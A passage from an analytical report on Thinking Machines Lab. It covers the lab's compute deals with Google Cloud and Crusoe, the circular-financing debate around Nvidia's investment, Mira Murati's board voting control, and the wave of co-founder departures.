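Thinking Machines already rents computing from at least two providers. Google Cloud (2026) announced on 22 April that the company, a customer since 2025, had signed a new agreement for more capacity, but did not disclose the agreement's price or length. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026) reported that a source had told TechCrunch the deal was worth "single-digit billions."

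That phrase covers anything from $1 billion to $9 billion. If the deal is worth $5 billion over four years, for example, it costs $1.25 billion a year, and some of the new money is already committed. Even $9 billion would pay for less than a year of one gigawatt of computing power.

The second provider is Crusoe, a data-centre company. In September it announced a contract worth $65 million a year to run models for Thinking Machines, mostly on Nvidia's B200 chips in small one-megawatt data centres, according to 金融界's *Crusoe与Thinking Machines签6500万美元年度算力合同* (2026). Crusoe's engineers also work to make the models run more efficiently. ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026) reports that the contract covers the Inkling models and two versions of GLM, an outside model family. At $5 per chip per hour, $65 million would rent about 1,500 chips all year.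 A gigawatt would cost roughly 200 times as much.

Having several providers protects Thinking Machines if one of them raises its prices or has an outage, but the company is just as dependent on Nvidia because both contracts use Nvidia chips. Google's agreement is for GB300 systems, from the Blackwell generation, and Nvidia says that Thinking Machines is expanding Tinker on them. In early tests, the company trained and ran models twice as fast on these systems as on the previous generation, which gives it less reason to try other chips.

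Google Cloud also rents out TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, as an alternative to Nvidia's. Tarre (2026) reports in *Mirendil taps Google Cloud AI hypercomputer for research* that Mirendil uses both TPUs and Nvidia systems on Google Cloud so it can match each job to suitable hardware. The arrangement also helped Mirendil get computing power quickly. Thinking Machines could do the same, but the March partnership commits it to designing its systems around Nvidia's hardware, and switching would cost more as it does more of that work.

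The Google agreement also creates some dependence. Thinking Machines uses Google's database, storage and cluster-management services as well as its machines, so moving Tinker elsewhere would mean rebuilding parts of it. Google also sells rival models under the Gemini name, and Nvidia competes in a small way by publishing open models called Nemotron.

For now, access to chips may matter more than independence. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a review of companies that rent out GPUs, said in September that "GPU supply has gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). A lab whose supplier is also a shareholder has a better chance of getting hardware during a shortage, and that advantage may be worth as much to Thinking Machines as the cash.

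### Where Nvidia's money goes

Nvidia's reported $2.5–3 billion would move in a loop, but the evidence for each step is not equally good.

| Step | What the companies have confirmed | What is reported or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys shares in Thinking Machines | It invested in March 2026 | The new $2.5–3 billion comes from reports of talks |
| Thinking Machines pays for computing | It has contracts with Google and Crusoe | How much of the new money it will spend this way |
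| The providers pay Nvidia for chips | Both run Thinking Machines' work on Nvidia hardware | How much they buy because of this customer |
| Nvidia's sales rise | – | Whether it would have sold the same chips to someone else |

Take a $5 billion round in which Nvidia supplies half. If 70% goes on computing, the providers receive $3.5 billion. In the yearly bill above, Nvidia's equipment accounts for 68% of the cost ($8 billion of $11.7 billion), so about $2.4 billion goes to Nvidia:

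**Nvidia's sales = $5 billion × 70% × 68% = about $2.4 billion**

Nvidia would therefore sell about as much hardware as it invested, and would also own 5.6% of Thinking Machines. Its own money would fund half of those sales, and the other investors' money would fund the rest. Nvidia would keep around $1.7 billion after manufacturing costs, at the 72–73% gross margin it expects for its next financial year.

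Nvidia also benefits from the timing. A provider buys the chips first and collects rent for years afterwards, so Nvidia gets paid long before Thinking Machines has finished paying the provider. If the whole gigawatt goes ahead, providers and their lenders will have spent up to $40 billion on Nvidia's equipment, 16 times Nvidia's $2.5 billion investment. The investment makes that spending more likely because it helps Thinking Machines look able to pay the rent.

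Nvidia may earn a third kind of income. Under a new arrangement for neoclouds, it guarantees a minimum revenue on part of a data centre's capacity, which makes lenders more willing to finance the building. In return, it takes a share of the rent above that minimum. Kress said, "we get paid twice." If Thinking Machines rents from such a data centre, Nvidia will own shares in the company, supply its chips and receive part of its rent.

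### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call this circular financing. The Next Web argues that "Nvidia is buying its own demand" and that the stock market treats the result as growth rather than a risk. Two days after the Thinking Machines report, Nvidia appeared as a backer of Nscale, a neocloud that buys its chips. In July, Nvidia took a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence, a lab without a product, which said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

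Part of the criticism is that Nvidia's investments make demand for its chips look stronger than it is. The Thinking Machines deal is too small to do this alone. Nvidia's $2.5 billion investment would bring back about $1.2 billion in sales over a year or more, while its revenue was $96 billion in a single quarter. But by August Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs, and it expected labs it supports financially to account for about a quarter of its business the following year.

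The other claim is that these investments push up startups' valuations, and the single deal matters a lot to this claim. Accel makes money only if its shares gain value, while Nvidia also profits from selling chips. If Nvidia would not otherwise have made the $1.2 billion in sales, it earns almost $900 million from them, which is like getting a third off the price of its shares. It could then accept a $40 billion valuation that would be too high for an ordinary investor.

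Kress answered the critics in August, speaking about Nvidia's support for AI labs in general. "We know some will call this circular financing," Kress said, adding that Nvidia sees it differently. Kress argued that the labs have proven technology and rapidly growing demand but lack the long credit history that lenders want before they finance data centres. Nvidia expects excellent returns on its shares in the labs. It also considers its risk limited, because other customers can use the same chips if a lab fails.

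Thinking Machines' chips would certainly be reusable, since the provider would own them and could rent them to someone else. That protects the provider and its lenders, but not the value of Thinking Machines' shares. The protection would also be weaker in a general downturn, when many labs might give up their chips at once. The description of labs with soaring usage fits OpenAI better than Thinking Machines, whose first product opened to everyone in December 2025.

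The shortage of chips is a better defence than any of these. Nvidia can't make enough chips to fill its orders, so it has little need to pay someone to place another one. If Thinking Machines did not take the chips, another customer would. Nvidia's extra profit from the deal is therefore probably close to zero for now, and so is the effective discount on its shares.

But Nvidia's support for the labs helps create the shortage. Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to growth "doubling" the next year, while supply would allow about 70%. If that means customers want to buy twice as much, for every $100 of sales this year they want $200 next year, and Nvidia can deliver $170. A quarter of that $170, about $42, would go to the labs it supports. Without their orders, demand would be at most $158, and there would be no shortage. This is an extreme case, since OpenAI and others could raise much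 of the money elsewhere. Still, the shortage isn't fully independent evidence of demand.

OpenAI's case is a partial test of whether demand for computing power depends on Nvidia's money. Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI shrank from $100 billion in a letter of intent to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), which describes circular financing as the deal's real legacy. OpenAI still had about 12 gigawatts of existing and planned commitments in August, so its demand does not seem to have depended on the other $70 billion. By then, though, Nvidia was helping it in other ways, including with the SoftBank Energy site.

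### What would settle the question for Thinking Machines

The most useful evidence would be other investors paying the same price as Nvidia. If Nvidia supplies half of a $5 billion round, other investors must supply the remaining $2.5 billion. Accel doesn't sell chips, so its agreement to lead at $40 billion would be some evidence. But it already owns shares from the seed round, and a high price makes those look more valuable. A large investment from a firm with no earlier stake and no business with the company would be more convincing, if it bought the same class of shares on the same terms as Nvidia.

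If Nvidia pays for its shares in instalments as Thinking Machines takes delivery of hardware, or offers cheaper chips alongside the investment, part of the share price is a payment for orders. Paying cash up front, with no conditions about suppliers, would suggest that Nvidia values the shares themselves. Neither company has published the terms of the March investment, so the terms of this one may never become public either.

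The last kind of evidence will take longer to appear. Thinking Machines' current revenue of perhaps $300–500 million would pay for 2–4% of a gigawatt's yearly rent, so investors would have to cover nearly all of the rest. Nvidia will have financed real demand slightly early if customers are paying most of the bill in two or three years, but the critics will have been right about this deal if Thinking Machines still needs Nvidia's money to rent Nvidia's chips.

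## Murati's control and the departure of co-founders

Investors who put in $5 billion at the reported price would own about a ninth of Thinking Machines, but they would have little say in how Murati runs it. In 2025, before the seed round closed, The Information cited documents given to potential investors in reporting that the round's terms gave Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. The company has not published the final terms, but in September 2026 The Next Web still described her as having voting control of the board.

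### How the board vote works

A startup's board approves budgets, share issues and major deals, and it hires and fires the chief executive. Directors normally have one vote each, so any three members of a five-member board can carry a vote. On Murati's terms, she has five votes and the other four directors have one each, so she wins 5–4 even if they all oppose her.

**Murati's votes = number of other directors + 1**

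Adding directors would not let the others outvote Murati, since eight other directors would have eight votes and she would have nine. If Accel got a board seat, its director could see the board's papers and question her plans, but could not help outvote her. A chair's casting vote is much weaker than Murati's voting power because it only breaks ties, so it would not help a chair who was losing 4–1.

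The other directors therefore can't dismiss Murati the way OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Murati briefly took over from him, according to The Verge's *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* (2026).

Murati still has legal duties to the company and its shareholders, who can sue a director for profiting at their expense. But American courts rarely second-guess honest business decisions that turn out badly, and such decisions are probably the bigger risk for someone investing at a $40 billion valuation.

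### Board votes and shareholder votes

Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few major decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. Founders with a powerful board vote usually want control of the shareholder vote too, because shareholders could otherwise remove them from the board.

Founders usually keep control through a class of shares with extra votes. The Information says such shares are common at sought-after startups, but that Murati's board vote is unusual even by comparison. A founder with enough of these shares can choose most of the directors, but each director then has one vote and may turn against the founder, a risk that Murati's board vote removes.

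Thinking Machines seems to have special founder shares as well. According to Wikipedia, the founding shareholders' votes count 100 times as much as those of regular shareholders. Founders with only 1% of the shares would then have 100 votes for every 99 held by everyone else. If they had 20% of the shares before a $5 billion round, their share of the votes would fall only from 96.2% to 95.6%.

It is unclear what happens to these votes when a founder leaves. Some companies convert a departing founder's special shares into ordinary ones, or arrange for the chief executive to vote them. Without such a rule, former co-founders who now work for rivals could still hold a large part of the founders' votes. A new investor would want to check this before signing.

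### What a new lead investor can still negotiate

There is no public report that the new round would change Murati's powers. The Next Web says investors at a $40 billion valuation are buying her judgement "with limited recourse." That is fair, but investors can still negotiate some protection.

Vetoes like those in the NVCA template normally depend on a separate vote of the preferred shareholders, in which neither Murati's board vote nor the founders' common shares count. Investors could use these vetoes to block a sale, for example, but not to force one, replace Murati or change what the company researches.

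Accel might not be able to block a decision alone. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the seed investors have 200 million preferred shares and a $5 billion round adds 150 million. If all preferred shares vote together, the new shares have 43% of the votes. If Nvidia buys half of the new shares, the other new investors have 21%. Accel's seed shares would add to its total, but to be sure of blocking a decision, it would still need a separate vote for the new shares or its own veto.

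Investors can also ask for information rights, which usually cover regular accounts and an annual budget. These rights are more useful than usual when a company publishes neither its revenue nor its costs. They would help Accel decide whether to invest again, but would not let it exit the investment if the figures were bad.

The liquidation preference gives investors the first claim on the proceeds of a sale, which limits their losses without requiring them to win a vote. But it pays out only if the company sells or shuts down, and Murati can refuse to sell. She could block a sale even if a buyer offered enough to return the investors' $5 billion.

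A sunset clause could also end Murati's extra votes on a set date or if she stepped down as chief executive, but none has been reported. The investors' best source of influence may be the company's need for more money. Thinking Machines will probably have to raise another round by 2028 to pay for computing, and Murati can't use her votes to make investors take part.

### Who left, and what each side said

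Other staff couldn't outvote Murati either, and by the end of July 2026, four of the six co-founders had left. Only Murati and the chief scientist, John Schulman, remained.

Andrew Tulloch was the first co-founder to leave. Meta approached more than a dozen of the company's researchers in August 2025, according to Contrary Research, and Tulloch left for Meta that October. Reports differ on his pay. The Next Web wrote in April 2026 that he reportedly received $1.5 billion over six years. 杨 (2026), in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, relays a more careful account from The Wall Street Journal, in which Tulloch turned down a Meta package that could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and a strong share price, then joined a few months later on undisclosed terms.

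The largest single loss came on 14 January 2026. Murati told staff at an all-hands meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, for poor performance and talking to competitors, according to The Information, as cited by The Decoder. Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team, resigned by Slack message before the meeting ended. In public, Murati wrote only that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph and that Soumith Chintala would replace him (Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*).

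OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired all three. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said the move had been "in the works for several weeks," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Kahn and Goldman quote Simo's memo to OpenAI's staff, in which she wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Murati had reportedly told her own staff that the reason was "unethical conduct." Simo wrote that OpenAI did not share these concerns.

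The two sides still disagreed in August. Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026), a brief second-hand summary, reports that Murati had told staff of "a history of performance, conduct and trust issues," while Zoph says she acted only after he gave notice. Both accounts could be partly true, since Simo's "several weeks" supports both Murati's complaint that Zoph was talking to a competitor and Zoph's claim that he was already leaving. Outsiders can't judge the allegations about his conduct. It matters more to investors that OpenAI had been recruiting senior staff for weeks and that Murati was reportedly surprised when two of them resigned.

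Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving by the next day, according to reports that Kahn and Goldman cite. In March, Meta hired Joshua Gross, the engineer who had built Tinker.

Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to go, left on 28 July for health reasons. She wrote that constant stress and work had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically" (Constantin, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, 2026). She had tried to take sick leave while the company was rushing to launch Inkling, and felt guilty about it, according to iFeng's *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026). Murati publicly replied in support of putting health first (CFi.CN, *OpenAI重聘AI安全专家加速递归自我改进研究*, 2026).

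A day later, OpenAI confirmed that Weng was returning to lead a team working on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The quick move surprised many people but doesn't contradict her explanation. Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026) points out that she wanted to give up a co-founder's open-ended responsibilities, not AI research, and was looking for a job with clearer limits.

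| Person | Role at Thinking Machines | Left | Went to | Later move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | October 2025 | Meta | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | Co-founder, chief technology officer | 14 January 2026 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, August 2026 |
| Luke Metz | Co-founder | 14 January 2026 | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |
| Sam Schoenholz | Founding team | 14 January 2026 | OpenAI | – |
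| Lia Guy | Researcher | January 2026 | OpenAI | – |
| Ian O'Connell | Researcher | January 2026 | – | – |
| Joshua Gross | Founding engineer, built Tinker | By March 2026 | Meta | – |
| Lilian Weng | Co-founder | 28 July 2026 | OpenAI | – |

Three of the four co-founders have since changed jobs again. Zoph left OpenAI after five months and is now a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*. Metz moved to Meta, according to Fried (2026), who confirmed the move with a source for *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Tulloch put off leaving Meta until it had launched its Muse models and assistant, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026). He was going to Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026), a reprint from another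 site.

### How much of the team has left

In November 2026 Стаценко reported that a third of the team had left. At a company with more than 150 people, that would mean at least 50 departures. The figure almost certainly comes from Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026), which in May counted 13 departures from a founding team of 42, or 31%. Seven had gone to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to xAI. Business Insider checked LinkedIn profiles and spoke to four sources, so the count is fairly reliable, but it covers only the founding team.

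Weng left after that count, which brings the total to at least 14 of 42, or a third. Huxiu still gives 13 after Weng's exit, probably because it repeats the May figure. The number may be higher by now, and nobody has published a count of later recruits who have left.

The company grew from 42 founding members to a staff of 150, even though 13 of them left. It must have hired at least 121 people, or about nine for each departure. By May, the remaining 29 founding members made up less than a fifth of the staff.

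Some of the recruits are well known. Chintala co-created PyTorch, the software that researchers use to build most AI models, and spent 11 years at Meta. Piotr Dollár, a former research director at Meta, also joined. TechCrunch's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain* (2026) found from LinkedIn profiles that the company was hiring more researchers from Meta than from any other employer. Carina Hong, the head of the AI startup Axiom Math, told Business Insider that Thinking Machines tried harder than any other company to poach Axiom's researchers.

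### Why people left

Money seems to be the main reason for the departures. One of those who left said rivals had offered some founding members well over $100 million each, spread over several years. A recruiter told Business Insider that he was advertising $1.5 million in cash "and up" for less senior staff. That is more than three times the $350,000–475,000 salary Thinking Machines lists for engineers.

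The timing of share vesting also mattered. Startup employees usually earn their shares over four years but receive none until they have stayed for one, known as the one-year cliff. Many founding members reached it in early 2026 and could then leave with a quarter of their shares. The cliff is a better explanation for Gross's exit in March than for Tulloch's, which came only eight months after the company's public launch.

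Suppose an early employee was granted 0.25% of the company, vesting evenly over four years and worth $30 million at the seed round's $12 billion post-money valuation. After a year, the employee would own $7.5 million of this stock and would earn another $7.5 million for each further year. A rival's offer of $100 million over four years is worth $25 million a year, so leaving would pay much better. At a $40 billion valuation, with no new shares issued in between, each further year at Thinking Machines would also be worth $25 million.

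The new valuation could therefore help the company keep employees, so Murati has a reason to want a high price as well as a large investment. The effect is weaker than the example suggests, because employees hold common stock, which is worth less than the investors' preferred shares and is hard to sell. Meta, by contrast, can pay in publicly traded shares, and Anthropic's shares have also traded publicly since November.

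Kahn and Goldman suggest two other causes: young labs struggle to get enough chips for research, and some staff found the product plans unclear. Thinking Machines has since signed large computing deals and released its own models, so both problems should matter less now. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the confusion about products had already eased by January, and that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise."

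Better-established labs also lose senior researchers. In July alone, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). This makes the departures from Thinking Machines weaker evidence of poor leadership by Murati, but they do no less harm to the company. Google has thousands of other researchers, while Thinking Machines had six co-founders and lost four of them in about ten months.

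Murati's control may also have contributed to the departures. Three of the people who left in January had reportedly urged her to strike a deal, but they had no way to force that change of direction. In most startups, unhappy co-founders can appeal to a board that can overrule the chief executive, whereas at Thinking Machines they could only persuade Murati or leave.

### What the departures mean for the company's value

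Thinking Machines released Inkling six months after Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left, which is some evidence that it could build a model without them. But a model takes months to plan and train, so the three may have done some of the early work. Inkling 2 Small is better evidence because it came out almost ten months after the January exits and scored far higher than Inkling-Small, which was also released after they left. Tinker also kept running and earning money after Gross left.

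The company can evidently replace departing staff well enough to keep improving its models. It is harder to know what it would have achieved if they had stayed. Its best model is still well behind the leading closed ones. The company probably lost some time by having to replace its chief technology officer and the engineer behind its main product within a few months.

Weng left after the company had secured more computing power and shipped its first model, so solving those problems did not end the departures. In March the company advertised a job, with a base salary of up to $425,000, redesigning how it grants equity to help it "attract and retain" staff. The new design may require more shares for employees, which would dilute every investor's stake.

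An investor buying in at $40 billion would now depend less on the founding team as a whole and more on Murati and Schulman. Losing Schulman would be serious, since he leads the research and is the only other co-founder left. If Murati left, it is unclear who, if anyone, would take over her extra votes. A sunset clause would settle that, and it might be easier to negotiate than a limit on her powers while she stays.
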